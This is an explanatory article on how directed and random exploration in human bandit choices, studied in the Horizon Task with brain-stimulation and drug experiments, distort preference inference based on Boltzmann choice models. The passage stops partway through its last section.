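# Directed and random exploration in human bandit choices, and how they mislead preference inference

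## Why a choice made to learn can look like a liking

People often choose among options they do not yet know well, such as dishes on an unfamiliar menu or brands of coffee in a foreign supermarket. Each choice gives them something to enjoy now and teaches them something they can use the next time they choose. Psychologists, economists and computer scientists call the tension between these two benefits the exploration–exploitation dilemma. People exploit when they take the option that looks best on present knowledge, and explore when they take a different one because it might turn out better. This complicates inferring what people value from what they choose, because a record of choices does not show whether someone picked an option to learn about it or because it was their favourite.

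A diner spends four weeks in a city and eats at the same restaurant every evening. On the second evening she has the ginger chicken and enjoys it. On the third she orders a fish curry she has never tried, which she expects to enjoy slightly less, if anything. She orders it because, if it turns out to be better than the chicken, she will have more than three weeks left to enjoy it. A waiter who sees only her orders and assumes that people order what they like will wrongly conclude that she prefers the curry or has tired of the chicken.

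The physicist Richard Feynman worked out the mathematics of roughly this case in the late 1970s, at a Thai restaurant in California, while his friend Ralph Leighton hesitated between his usual ginger chicken and something new. Feynman never published the analysis, but *Resolving Feynman's Restaurant Problem* (Christian, Russek and Griffiths, 2026) reconstructed it from his handwritten notes. *The math of choosing a restaurant meal is revealed*, in Science News, explains the solution, a threshold that starts high and falls as the nights run out. Each night the diner compares the best dish she has found so far with the threshold. If the dish scores above it, she orders that dish for all the remaining nights, and if not, she tries something new. So a diner whose opinion of the chicken never changes may pass it over in the first week and order it every night in the last. Her choice changes with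 her horizon, the number of later choices in which she could use new information.

### Liking, value estimate and choice

Researchers study this problem with the bandit task, named after the slot machine or "one-armed bandit". A participant chooses repeatedly among options, called arms, whose average payoffs she does not know. *Revisiting the Role of Uncertainty-Driven Exploration in a (Perceived) Non-Stationary World* (Guo and Yu, 2021) describes the classical version, in which each arm's payoffs follow a fixed distribution and choosing an arm reveals only what that arm paid. The diner's menu has the same structure, because she can learn how the curry tastes only by going without the chicken that evening.

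An observer, meaning a person or machine trying to infer what the chooser values, has to distinguish her liking, her value estimate and her choice. Her liking is how much she values an option for its own payoff, leaving aside anything that choosing it would teach her. Her value estimate is her current belief about that payoff, and it may be wrong. The observer sees only her choice. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a film service user who samples several genres before finding out that thrillers suit him best. He may have liked thrillers from the start, but for some weeks neither his value estimates nor his viewing history reflected it.

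Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2025), in *Preference discovery*, tested how fully people discover their own tastes. In an online experiment, they gave participants fictitious goods and fixed in advance how much each good was worth to them. Participants began with only guesses about these values. They eventually learned most of their assigned preferences but not all, sampled new goods less over time, and reversed their choices mainly in the early rounds. An observer who took an early reversal for a change of taste would have been mistaken, because the tastes were fixed.

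Apart from any errors in her estimates, a chooser who wants to learn can pick the option she currently expects to like less. *Preference discovery and experimentation* (Cooke, 2017) defines this behavior for a consumer who is unsure of her own tastes. She chooses today between the same two options under two different conditions. In one, neither option will be available tomorrow, so anything she learns about them is useless. In the other, she will choose between the same two again tomorrow. If her choice today differs between the conditions, Cooke counts her as experimenting, that is, acting on purpose to resolve her uncertainty. Liking cannot explain the difference, because she would enjoy each option today just as much in either condition.

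### Two ways of exploring

*Humans Use Directed and Random Exploration to Solve the Explore–Exploit Dilemma* (Wilson, Geana and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes two strategies. In directed exploration, the chooser favours an option because choosing it yields more information. Models represent this with an information bonus, an amount added to the option's value for what it would teach. In random exploration, she chooses more variably when information is worth more, so she sometimes picks, by chance, options that she knows less well or that look worse. A review by Wilson, Bonawitz and colleagues reports that many organisms use both strategies.

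Directed exploration is worthwhile because a trial can gain more than it loses. If the curry disappoints, the diner loses some enjoyment on one evening and goes back to chicken, but if it turns out better, she gains on every evening that remains. This advantage disappears on the last night, when she can no longer act on what she learns, so a sensible information bonus shrinks as the horizon shortens.

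Random exploration, which involves sometimes picking what looks like the worse dish for no particular reason, has a less obvious benefit. It gives the diner a chance to correct a wrong value estimate. Suppose the kitchen burned the curry on the one night she tried it. If she always orders the dish she currently rates highest, she will never order the curry again or find out that the burning was an accident. Some variability in her choices gives the curry another chance. It also spares her a hard calculation. Wang and Wilson (2026), in *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions*, point out that computing the best possible sequence of choices is intractable in most such problems, whereas adding noise to the values is simple and can come close to optimal performance if done properly, which mostly means adding more noise early and less later.

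Variability in choices counts as random exploration only if it rises with the usefulness of information. Decision noise is the choice variability that a fitted model does not explain, whether it comes from slips, inattention or anything else the model leaves out. A diner who chooses as erratically on her final evening as on her third gives no sign of exploring. A single stretch of choices with a constant horizon cannot separate random exploration from ordinary inconsistency, because it cannot show whether variability rises when information is more useful.

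### Reading value from choice frequency

How would an observer turn a list of orders into a statement about liking? The crudest rule is to say that the chosen dish is the preferred one. Economists call preferences inferred in this way revealed preferences. Since people plainly do not choose the same thing every time, most working methods soften the rule with an allowance for noise. According to Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, the most common such allowance in machine learning is the Boltzmann choice model. It makes the probability of a choice rise exponentially with its value:

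P(a) ∝ exp(β · V(a))

Here V(a) is the value of option a, and β is a fixed number that sets how reliably the chooser picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and in the limit of large β she always takes the best option. The formula predates its use in computing. Economists and psychologists, as *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) notes, call it the Luce–Shepard choice rule, after work that Roger Shepard and Duncan Luce published in the late 1950s.

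The observer's trick is to run the formula backwards. With two options A and B, dividing one probability by the other and taking logarithms gives

V(A) − V(B) = (1/β) · ln[P(A) / P(B)]

The observer replaces the probabilities with observed frequencies and calculates the difference in value. If the diner orders chicken three times as often as curry, the logarithm of 3 is about 1.1, and with β set to 1 the observer concludes that chicken is worth 1.1 units more to her. If she orders them equally often, the observer concludes that she values them equally. With few observations, a careful observer starts from a prior over possible values and updates it by Bayes' rule, but still uses the formula to relate her choices to her values.

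Now put a learning chooser behind the same data. Let Q(a) be her value estimate for option a, b(a) the information bonus that she gives it, and β* her actual reliability, which random exploration lowers. Her choices follow P(a) ∝ exp(β* · [Q(a) + b(a)]). Guo and Yu use a formula of this kind, with a bonus proportional to the chooser's uncertainty about the option. An observer who knows nothing of the bonus, and who assumes the reliability β, will recover

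inferred difference = (β*/β) · [ (Q(A) − Q(B)) + (b(A) − b(B)) ]

That line contains two distinct errors. The information bonus adds to the inferred value of the lesser-known option and can reverse the ranking, so that a dish the diner expects to enjoy less comes out as her favourite. As she gets to know the dish, the bonus fades, and her liking for it seems to the observer to decline when only her curiosity has. When β* is smaller than β, the extra noise scales every inferred difference towards zero, so a diner with firm opinions looks nearly indifferent. Given enough choices, noise alone doesn't change the ranking.

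The shrinkage is also easy to miss, because choices alone determine only the product of reliability and value. Strong likings with a lot of noise therefore produce the same choice frequencies as weak likings with little noise. Within one stretch of behaviour this may not matter, because all the gaps shrink by the same factor. But it distorts comparisons across people or across time. A newcomer and a regular who like the same dishes equally will seem to differ in how much they care.

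Even a perfect correction for both errors would give the observer only Q, the value estimate, not how much the learner likes the option. The Boltzmann model describes a failure to pick the best option reliably. Abdel Sadek and colleagues stress that it is not a model of learning or exploration, and in their analysis they have to assume separately that the learner's estimates converge on the truth. Theirs is one of a small group of inference methods that model learning directly.

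### Why the record cannot settle the matter

In ordinary choice data, an observer usually cannot estimate information bonuses by checking whether the chooser leans towards options she knows less well. Guo and Yu attribute this to sampling bias, which creates the reward-information confound. The chooser learns only about the options she picks, and she picks the better ones more often. She therefore ends up knowing most about the options she values most, and is uncertain mainly about those she thinks little of.

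Suppose the diner chose chicken at twelve of fifteen dinners, curry at two and soup at one. The twelve chicken dinners reflect both how highly she rates chicken and how well she knows it. A strong liking for chicken, offset by some curiosity about everything else, would produce roughly this record, but so would a mild liking for chicken combined with a dislike of surprises. The soup could be an experiment, a whim or a slip. In a statistical model with separate weights for value and information, these two predictors move in opposite directions, so a change in one weight can offset a change in the other with little loss of fit.

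Before 2014, some bandit studies had found directed exploration and others had looked for it and found none. Wilson and colleagues suggested the confound as one reason for the disagreement. The researchers in those studies knew every payoff their participants had received. An observer of everyday choices, such as the waiter, usually sees no payoffs, so he cannot even tell whether the curry was good. Laboratory experiments can remove this confound by forcing the first few choices, so that the experimenter, rather than the participant's taste, determines what she knows.

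Forced choices leave some ambiguity, because the observer still needs a model of how the chooser learns. Guo and Yu reanalysed a three-armed bandit experiment that used forced choices with 21 participants, and compared several models of how people update their value estimates. The best-fitting model let estimates drift back towards a central value between observations, as if participants believed that payoffs might change, although the payoffs did not. This model gave a much larger uncertainty bonus than the alternatives and attributed slightly less of the participants' choice to chance. The choices were the same in every analysis, so the poorer learning models had attributed some deliberate information seeking to chance.

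### When errors do not cancel

One could reply that every method of measurement has error in it, and that enough data will take care of the rest. That holds for plain error. A slip is as likely to favour one dish as another, slips cancel over many dinners, and the Boltzmann model was built to absorb them. A departure that pushes the same way each time does not cancel, and more data then makes the observer more confident of a wrong answer. Directed exploration is of this kind for as long as it lasts, since it always leans towards the lesser-known option. (It is not a failure of rationality in the chooser. It departs only from the observer's assumption that she picks whatever she expects to enjoy most now.)

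*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) made the general argument early, using simulated people walking to lunch. Its model uses Bayes' rule to infer a person's likings, beliefs, noise level and susceptibility to temptation jointly from the route they take. In one example, a person goes to a doughnut shop twice and a vegetarian café once, taking a detour to the café that avoids walking past the doughnuts. Although the person chose doughnuts more often, the model gave a probability of 0.59 that they prefer the café, because someone who likes the café but gives in to nearby temptation would behave this way. A version of the model without temptation concluded that the person prefers doughnuts and treated the detour as noise.

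Their treatment of ignorance is closer to the diner's situation. Suppose the person walks towards a noodle shop, finds it closed and settles for the café. The noodle shop may be the person's favourite, but it never appears among their choices. An observer who assumes that people know what is open cannot reach that explanation.

The evidence from human judges in the same paper is weaker. Of 50 people who saw the three lunches, 54 per cent inferred a preference for the café, with a margin of 7 points either way, so the figure does not clearly differ from an even split. The paper shows that an observer can mistake a false belief for a preference. It does not study how people explore their own tastes, because its simulated people lack only knowledge of which shops are open.

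In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated choosers with several systematic biases, such as short-sightedness and undue optimism, and compared observers who modelled the bias with observers who treated it as noise. Treating it as noise sometimes left the observer worse off than making no inference and keeping the prior. They did not simulate exploration, so the size of this effect does not carry over to it. An observer who modelled the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did better than one who assumed noise, which is encouraging because nobody will know a diner's exact information bonus.

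Adjusting β to fit the chooser is an easier repair, but it works only in part. Ghosal and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, found that fitting β helps with simulated biased choosers, but that a tuned Boltzmann model cannot always capture systematic bias. For exploration, this is because β in the formula above rescales the bracket but cannot remove the bonus from it. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, argue that if the Boltzmann model fails to explain behaviour when the observer knows the rewards, it cannot recover the right rewards from behaviour when the observer doesn't know them. A laboratory can test whether the model explains behaviour under known rewards, because the experimenter sets the payoffs in a bandit task.

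## The Horizon Task: separating information seeking from noise

In 2014 Wilson and colleagues published the Horizon Task, an experiment in which they controlled what each participant knew about two options and varied how many choices she had left. She had one free choice in some games and six in others. As in Cooke's test for experimenting, a difference between her choices in the two kinds of game suggests that she is choosing in order to learn. But in the Horizon Task, each participant makes hundreds of such choices, for payoffs that the experimenter knows.

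### How a game runs

Geana, who co-wrote the 2014 paper, describes the procedure in her Princeton doctoral thesis, *Information Sampling, Learning and Exploration* (2015). Thirty-one students each played 320 short games. In each game, they chose repeatedly between two slot machines on a screen, each paying between 1 and 100 points a play. Each machine's payoffs followed a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 8 points, so about two-thirds of them fell within 8 points of the machine's average. One machine's average was 40 or 60 points, and the other's was 4, 8, 12, 20 or 30 points higher or lower.

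The instructions told the students that the averages stayed constant within a game, that the spread of the payoffs never changed, and that one machine was always better on average. The students did not know which machine was better, or by how much.

The computer dictated the first four plays of every game. A green square marked the machine the student had to play, and each payoff stayed on the screen for the rest of the game. In [1 3] games she had to play one machine once and the other three times, and in [2 2] games she had to play each machine twice. Then she chose for herself, once in half of the games and six times in the other half. Empty boxes on the machines showed her from the start how many plays the game would have.

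Suppose the left machine has paid 50 on its single play and the right machine has paid 44, 58 and 48, so both average 50. A student with one free choice has no reason to prefer either, unless she likes or dislikes uncertainty for its own sake. If she has six free choices, she has a good reason to try the left machine, because she knows less about it and can use what she learns in later choices.

The researchers analysed only the first free choice, even in games with six free choices, because the instructed plays keep a student's knowledge independent of her taste only up to that point. *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex in directed, but not random, exploration* (Zajkowski, Kossut and Wilson, 2017) reports the correlation between which machine was better and which one the participant had played more. The correlation was about zero at the first free choice and soon turned positive,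 so the confound between reward and information returns within a single game.

### What one more play is worth

Another play of the left machine doubles the number of payoffs the student has seen from it, from one to two, while another play of the right machine adds only a third, from three to four. *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions* calls the machine played once the more informative option for this reason.

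To estimate the advantage roughly in points, suppose that the student had no idea beforehand what a machine might pay, and that with six choices ahead she uses the first as a test and then stays with whichever machine looks better for the other five. A second payoff from the left machine would change her estimate of its average by an amount with a standard deviation of about 5.7 points. For a fourth payoff from the right machine, the standard deviation would be only about 2.3 points. Larger changes are worth more to her because she can leave a machine that pays poorly.

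Now let the left machine's observed average lie d points below the right's. Testing it costs d points on the first choice. The test is worth that price as long as

d < 5 · [G(5.7, d) − G(2.3, d)]

where G(s, d) is the average amount by which a bell-shaped surprise with standard deviation s exceeds d, counting as zero whenever it falls short. The second G is there because testing the right machine can pay off too, if it disappoints and sends her to the left one. The two sides balance when d is about 4. With six choices ahead, then, a student who reasons this way should try the lesser-known machine even when it looks up to 4 points worse. With one free choice, the 5 in the formula becomes 0, and she should give up nothing at all.

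### Fitting a bonus and a noise level

The choice model that the researchers fitted has the same ingredients as the description of the learning diner in the previous section, but here they can measure most of them. It gives the difference in value between the right and the left machine as

ΔQ = ΔR + A · ΔI + b + n

and the participant chooses right when ΔQ is positive. ΔR is the difference between the average payoffs she saw in the four instructed plays. ΔI is +1 if the right machine is the lesser-known one, −1 if the left one is, and 0 in [2 2] games. A is the information bonus, in points. The term b allows for a habit of favouring one side of the screen. The last term, n, is decision noise, which the model draws afresh for each choice from a logistic distribution, a bell shape with slightly heavier tails than the Gaussian. Because the noise is logistic, the probability of choosing right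 has a simple form:

P(right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ΔR + A · ΔI + b) / σ))

The noise scale σ is also measured in points. When one machine leads by σ points, counting everything in the inner bracket, the participant chooses it 73 per cent of the time. This rises to 88 per cent for a lead of 2σ and 95 per cent for a lead of 3σ. In the Boltzmann formula, β is equivalent to 1/σ.

The researchers estimated A, b and σ separately for each participant and each horizon. They could separate A from σ only because the payoffs varied between games. If the two machines always showed equal averages and a participant chose the lesser-known one 73 per cent of the time, a bonus of 8 points with a noise scale of 8 would explain her choices as well as a bonus of 2 with a noise scale of 2, since only the ratio matters. When ΔR varies from game to game, plotting how often she picks the lesser-known machine against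 how far ahead or behind it is gives an S-shaped curve. A bonus shifts the curve sideways, so that she picks each machine equally often when the lesser-known one trails by A points, rather than when ΔR = 0. Noise flattens the curve without moving that point.

Researchers can also measure both kinds of exploration without fitting a model. In the [1 3] games, they calculate how often participants choose the lesser-known machine, a proportion called p(high info). In the [2 2] games, where both machines offer equal information, they calculate how often participants choose the one with the lower observed average, called p(low mean). When the horizon is longer, directed exploration should raise p(high info) and random exploration should raise p(low mean).

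These proportions are easy to understand, but Zajkowski and colleagues warn that a side bias or the way people learn from payoffs can influence both. Noise can also affect p(high info). Suppose someone dislikes uncertainty enough to subtract 5 points from the value of the lesser-known machine at either horizon, and never explores on purpose. With equal observed averages and a noise scale of 5, she picks that machine 27 per cent of the time. If her noise scale doubles to 10 in the longer games, she picks it 38 per cent of the time. Her p(high info) has risen by 11 percentage points even though she isn't seeking information. In the fitted model, her A would stay at −5 and only σ would change, which is the main reason to fit the model as well as count choices.

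### What participants did

Longer horizons changed both quantities in the original experiment. With six choices ahead, students were evenly split between the two machines when the lesser-known one had averaged 8 points less. They behaved as if the chance to learn about it were worth 8 points, one standard deviation of the payoffs. The fitted bonus was higher than in the one-choice games (t(29) = 5.05, p < 0.0001), and it rose for 25 of the 30 students in the analysis.

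Their choices also followed the observed averages less closely. Decision noise rose in 28 of the 30 participants, and the statistical evidence was even stronger (F(1,119) = 65.97, p < 0.00000001). Noise was slightly higher in [1 3] games than in [2 2] games, but the longer horizon raised it by about as much in both. The increase in [2 2] games supports the claim that random exploration is a separate strategy, because those games have no lesser-known machine for a bonus to favour.

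Geana also compared the students with an ideal player by simulating optimal choices and fitting the same model to them. Both bonuses rose with the horizon, but the students' bonus was larger than the ideal player's. The rough calculation above also gave a smaller bonus than the students', 4 points compared with 8. The ideal player has no decision noise. Geana suggests that the students' noise may partly make up for their badly set bonus, but the experiment did not test this.

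Later groups of participants reproduced the pattern with varying clarity. *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration* (Sadeghiyeh, Wang and colleagues, 2020) reports the simple proportions for 82 students in Arizona who did the task. *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans* (Warren, Wilson and colleagues, 2017) reports a drug trial in which 22 people did the task, and the placebo sessions show how large the fitted noise is. Wang and Wilson (2026) found both effects again in 65 people.

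| Measure on the first free choice | One choice left | Six choices left | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the machine with the lower average, [2 2] games | 28.8% | 35.5% | Sadeghiyeh and colleagues |
| Chose the lesser-known machine, [1 3] games | 51.5% | 54.9% | Sadeghiyeh and colleagues |
| Fitted decision noise, [2 2] games | 4.2 | 6.4 | Warren and colleagues |
| Fitted decision noise, [1 3] games | 5.2 | 9.8 | Warren and colleagues |

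The Arizona figures are much smaller than the original ones. The rise in p(low mean) is solid, but the rise in p(high info) is only 3.4 percentage points and could be chance (p = 0.084). Of the 82 students, 57 chose the worse-looking machine more often when the horizon was long, but only 47 chose the lesser-known machine more often, which is close to the 41 expected by chance. So even if the average person has a large information bonus, it would be rash to assume that any particular person does.

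The one-choice column shows that these students still picked the machine with the lower average in more than a quarter of the [2 2] games, even though they had no later choices to learn for. An observer should expect a good deal of inconsistency even from someone who has stopped exploring.

### Two misreadings in numbers

Suppose an observer sees which machine each participant chooses and wants to work out how much she values it. As in the previous section, he multiplies the log odds by the noise scale.

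Consider a participant who has seen equal averages from both machines. She expects the same payoff from each, and in the sense that matters here she likes them equally. She has six choices ahead, an information bonus of 8 points and a noise scale of 8. The probability that she chooses the lesser-known machine is

1 / (1 + exp(−8/8)) = 0.73

Over many such games the observer sees her choose it 73 per cent of the time. Suppose he knows that her noise scale is exactly 8. He computes 8 · ln(0.73/0.27), gets about 8, and concludes that she expects 8 points more from that machine than from the other. In fact she expects the same from both, and the 8 points are entirely her information bonus.

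The original data could lead to the same error. Students with six choices ahead picked the lesser-known machine half the time even when it had averaged 8 points less than the other. An observer who reads an even split as indifference would wrongly conclude that the students valued the two machines equally.

Noise misleads in another way. Take a [2 2] game, with no bonus in play, in which one machine is better by 10 points and the participant has seen as much. With one choice left her noise scale is 5, and she picks the better machine with probability

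1 / (1 + exp(−10/5)) = 0.88

With six choices ahead her noise scale is 10, and the probability falls to

1 / (1 + exp(−10/10)) = 0.73

She knows as much as before and expects the same 10 points. An observer who measured her noise in the short games and still assumes a scale of 5 computes 5 · ln(0.73/0.27) and gets 5, half of her actual preference. A doubling of the noise is plausible, since in the placebo sessions of Warren and colleagues the noise nearly doubled in [1 3] games and rose by about half in [2 2] games.

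The observer still has the ranking right, but his estimate would mislead him if he had to weigh her preference against a price.

Both examples give the same 73 per cent. A participant who expects no difference and has a bonus of 8 and a noise scale of 8 can produce it, and so can one who expects a difference of 10 and has a noise scale of 10. So would a third who expects a difference of 5 and has a noise scale of 5.

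### What comparing the horizons identifies

A participant may prefer the lesser-known machine for reasons other than learning. Some people like to gamble when the odds are uncertain and others avoid it, a preference psychologists call an attitude to ambiguity. The lesser-known machine is always the more ambiguous one, so in a single choice a taste for ambiguity is indistinguishable from curiosity, and a distaste for it can hide curiosity completely.

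These attitudes appear to be strong. In the one-choice games of Sadeghiyeh and colleagues, where information was useless, one student chose the lesser-known machine 19 per cent of the time and another chose it 84 per cent of the time. Some of that spread is due to chance, but probably not all of it.

The long horizon therefore needs a baseline, and the one-choice games supply it. Write a for everything that makes a participant favour the lesser-known machine regardless of the future, and e for the extra amount she adds when she can use what she learns. The fitted bonuses are then

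A(one choice) = a
A(six choices) = a + e

and subtracting the first from the second leaves e, which is directed exploration proper. Warren and colleagues give this as the purpose of the one-choice games, which control for individual leanings towards or away from ambiguity and for individual variability. The same subtraction applied to σ removes the noise that a participant shows whatever the horizon.

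A participant's bonus in the long games can be misleading without their baseline from the short games. Suppose one participant dislikes ambiguity by 6 points and adds 8 when the horizon is long, so her bonus in the long games is 2. Another likes ambiguity by 8 points and adds nothing, so his bonus is 8 in both short and long games. Anyone who looked only at the long games would conclude that he is the keener explorer, even though the longer horizon doesn't change his bonus.

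The subtraction also corrects for what participants expect before they see any payoffs. Suppose a participant starts each game expecting 60 points from any machine, and gives that expectation as much weight as one actual payoff. After a machine pays 50 once, she expects 55 from it, the average of 60 and 50. If a machine has paid an average of 50 over three plays, she expects 52.5, because her initial expectation has only a quarter of the weight. She will favour the lesser-known machine by 2.5 points even if she has no curiosity or liking for ambiguity. A model that calculates ΔR directly from the observed averages will count those 2.5 points as part of the bonus.

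Zajkowski and colleagues fitted a model that includes such a starting expectation, but they could not fully separate it from the bonus using the data. When they compared two sessions by the same people, higher estimates of the change in the starting expectation went with lower estimates of the change in the bonus, within each horizon. The correlation disappeared when they instead measured how much the bonus grew from games with one choice to games with six. A participant's optimism about an unfamiliar machine should be the same in short and long games, so subtracting the short-game bonus from the long-game bonus cancels it out.

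The design measures how much more a participant favours the lesser-known machine, and how much more variable her choices become, when she can use the information in later choices. It does not show why she favours or avoids that machine when she has no later choices, because optimism and a taste for ambiguity both contribute to a.

Even the changes depend on the assumption that only the value of information differs between a first choice out of six and an only choice, which the experiment itself cannot test. This is fairly safe for the bonus, because it is hard to think of another reason why the same person, facing the same four payoffs, would lean further towards the machine she knows less about when she has more choices left. It is less safe for noise, because a participant may take less care over a choice when five more are coming and each one matters less to her total. Her curve would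 then flatten just as it would if she were exploring at random. *Separating random and deterministic sources* points out that some of the decision noise may also follow a rule that the researchers have not thought of.

A flatter curve also doesn't show whether the noise has grown or the participant has given less weight to the payoffs, because the model fixes the weight of ΔR at 1, so σ absorbs any change. *The dynamics of explore–exploit decisions reveal a signal-to-noise mechanism for random exploration* found the same shift and flattening in the same task, and describes random exploration in terms of the signal-to-noise ratio for a related reason. The distinction hardly matters for the observer, since either change shrinks the differences he infers.

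### Why an outside observer cannot make the same subtraction

The experimenter and the observer are working on the same equation from opposite ends. Leave out the side bias, rearrange the choice formula, and it reads

σ · ln[P / (1 − P)] = ΔR + A · ΔI

The experimenter sets the payoffs and the instructed plays, so she knows ΔR and ΔI in every game and uses the choices to find A and σ. The observer wants to find ΔR, but he has only P and would also need A, σ and ΔI.

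The waiter might try the experimenter's method of comparing choices at a long horizon with choices at a short one. The diner from the previous section seems well suited to this, because she has more than three weeks of dinners ahead of her in her first week and none on her last night. If she orders the curry often in the first week and seldom in the last, he might subtract the last week's rate from the first week's and attribute the difference to curiosity.

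In the experiment that works because the participant stands in the same position in both kinds of game, having seen similar payoffs and made the same number of plays. The diner's position changes every evening. Assume for simplicity that her noise stays constant, and let ΔR now stand for the difference between her value estimates of curry and chicken, since she has no averages on a screen. When the waiter subtracts late from early, he gets

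(ΔR early − ΔR late) + a · (ΔI early − ΔI late) + e · ΔI early

The experimenter controls the payoffs, which makes the first bracket zero, at least on average over many games, and she controls the instructed plays, which makes the second bracket zero. This leaves e multiplied by an information difference that she chose. The waiter controls neither, so his subtraction gives a single number that combines what the diner has learned about the food, how her familiarity with it has changed, and her curiosity.

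Two diners can change their orders in the same way for different reasons. Suppose their enjoyment of dinner is measured on the same scale of points, and both have a noise scale of 8. The first expects to enjoy the curry and the chicken equally, but has a bonus of 8 for the curry because she hardly knows it. She orders it 73 per cent of the time in the first week. By the last week she has found that she does like them equally, her bonus has gone, and she orders the curry half the time. The second diner has no curiosity. She arrives believing that the curry is 8 points better, so she also orders it 73 per cent of the time at first. Then she learns that it is no better than the chicken, and she too ends up ordering it half the time. The waiter's subtraction gives 8 points for both diners. That accurately measures the first diner's curiosity, but for the second it measures a mistaken belief that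 she has since corrected.

More evenings would not help him, because the diner's horizon shortens as her knowledge grows. On her last night, she cannot know as little as she did on her third. In the laboratory, each new game has new machines, so the participant starts again without knowing what they pay.

The waiter may not know her horizon either. It depends on when she expects to leave and whether she plans to come back, and she may change her mind about both. Participants in the Horizon Task, by contrast, know their horizon because they can count the empty boxes on the screen.

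He would learn more by comparing different customers than by comparing different evenings. Suppose many visitors have each eaten the chicken three times and the curry once, and some fly home tomorrow while others are staying for a month. If length of stay is unrelated to taste in food, and the earlier dinners are too, then the difference between the two groups' orders would reflect exploration. The second condition is hard to meet, since most visitors who have eaten the chicken three times did so because they liked it, unless someone else ordered for them.

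## Stimulation, drugs, losses and impatience in the Horizon Task

The waiter could not isolate the diner's curiosity because her knowledge and her horizon changed together. In a laboratory, researchers can keep the games and payoffs the same and change the player, by giving her a drug or briefly dampening activity in part of her brain. If her choices then shift, an observer who infers that the machines have become better or worse is mistaken.

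This argument has a gap, because a drug might change what she likes as well as how she explores. The one-choice games help to distinguish the two. If the drug changed how much she likes points or uncertain machines, her choices would change in those games as well as in the long ones. A change only in the long games therefore suggests that the drug changed how she explores.

### Dampening the frontopolar cortex

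Earlier studies had linked the frontopolar cortex, at the very front of the brain, to exploration, but some of them defined exploration as choosing the lesser-known option and others as choosing the worse one. Zajkowski and colleagues used the Horizon Task to separate the two.

The researchers held a magnetic coil over the right frontopolar cortex and delivered 600 pulses in 40 seconds, which can make the tissue underneath less excitable for up to 50 minutes. Participants then played 160 games, which took about 43 minutes. In a control session at least five days earlier or later, the same people received the pulses at the top of the head. Of 31 volunteers, 25 supplied complete data. Five played at chance level in both sessions, and one did not come back for the second.

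After the control stimulation, participants chose the lesser-known machine more often when they had six choices left than when they had one. Frontopolar stimulation reduced that difference (F(1,24) = 4.96, p = 0.036) because participants chose the lesser-known machine less often in the six-choice games. Their choices in the one-choice games hardly changed. Stimulation had no detectable effect on how often participants chose the worse-looking machine in [2 2] games, or on how much this frequency rose with the horizon (p = 0.28).

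In the fitted model, stimulation lowered the information bonus in the six-choice games by about 4.8 points, with a 99 per cent probability that the true change was a decrease. It also reduced the growth of the bonus from one-choice to six-choice games by about 3.1 points, with a 94 per cent probability of a true decrease. The second measure is safer because a participant's starting expectation cancels out of it.

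A change of this size would affect what an observer infers from choices. The participant in the previous section with a bonus of 8 points and a noise scale of 8 chose the lesser-known machine 73 per cent of the time when the averages were equal. Reducing her bonus by 4.8 points lowers that figure to 60 per cent. An observer who converts these percentages into values will conclude that the machine's advantage has fallen from 8 points to 3.2, even though she has seen the same payoffs from it.

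The experiment has weaknesses. The researchers increased the sample from 16 to 31 participants after reviewers commented. Adding people after a first analysis makes a chance finding more likely, and the p-value of 0.036 is close to the usual 0.05 threshold. Magnetic pulses also spread, so neighbouring regions involved in valuing options may have contributed to the effect. In this version of the task, each payoff disappeared after half a second, so stimulation might have acted on participants' memory of the payoffs, although poor memory should have affected the one-choice games too.

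### A drug that changed the noise

The ADHD drug atomoxetine raises noradrenaline levels. Noradrenaline is a chemical messenger that affects how strongly brain cells respond to their inputs. According to one influential theory, a high resting level of it makes behaviour more variable and so promotes exploration. Warren and colleagues therefore expected the drug to increase random exploration but not change directed exploration.

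Twenty-two students took a single 40-milligram dose in one session and a placebo in another, a week apart, without being told which was which. About three hours after taking the pill, they played 120 games with one, six or eleven free choices.

As predicted for directed exploration, atomoxetine had no detectable effect on the information bonus (p = 0.60) or on how the bonus changed with the horizon (p = 0.78). Decision noise changed in the opposite direction from the one expected, rising less with the horizon on atomoxetine than on placebo (F(2,252) = 4.73, p < 0.01).

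| Fitted decision noise | Placebo | Atomoxetine |
|---|---|---|
| [2 2] games, one choice left | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| [2 2] games, six choices left | 6.4 | 7.2 |
| [2 2] games, eleven choices left | 9.6 | 7.1 |
| [1 3] games, one choice left | 5.2 | 6.2 |
| [1 3] games, six choices left | 9.8 | 7.6 |
| [1 3] games, eleven choices left | 9.7 | 8.7 |

The drug's effect on noise was uneven across games. In [1 3] games, going from one choice to six raised noise by 4.6 points on placebo but by only 1.4 on the drug. Part of the smaller rise is due to a higher starting point, since the drug tended to increase noise in the one-choice games (p = 0.07). In [2 2] games, which are a cleaner test of random exploration, noise was a little higher on the drug with six choices left and lower only with eleven.

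If the results for the eleven-choice [2 2] games are taken at face value, then when one machine is ahead by 10 points, a typical participant would choose it 74 per cent of the time on placebo and 80 per cent on atomoxetine. An observer who relied on her noise level measured on placebo would infer from the second figure a preference of about 13 points instead of 10. Her earnings would not reveal the mistake, because participants averaged nearly the same on the drug (52.4 points a choice) as on placebo (52.2).

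Warren and colleagues offer several explanations for the reversal. Noradrenaline may reduce noise. The students may have been tired after a brain scan and a demanding letter-identification task, and the drug may have restored their attention. Or the drug may have strengthened short bursts of noradrenaline instead of raising the resting level. Warren and colleagues proposed these explanations after seeing the result, and the experiment cannot show which is right.

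### Choosing without regard to value

Decision noise in the Horizon Task model is sensitive to value. A participant with a noise scale of 8 often picks a machine that looks 4 points worse but almost never one that looks 40 points worse. A diner who points at the menu with her eyes closed ignores value, so she is as likely to pick a dish she hates as her second favourite. In *Human complex exploration strategies are enriched by noradrenaline-modulated heuristics*, Dubois, Habicht and colleagues (2021) tested whether people sometimes choose this way. They also tested for novelty seeking, a simple relative of directed exploration in which only an untried option earns a bonus.

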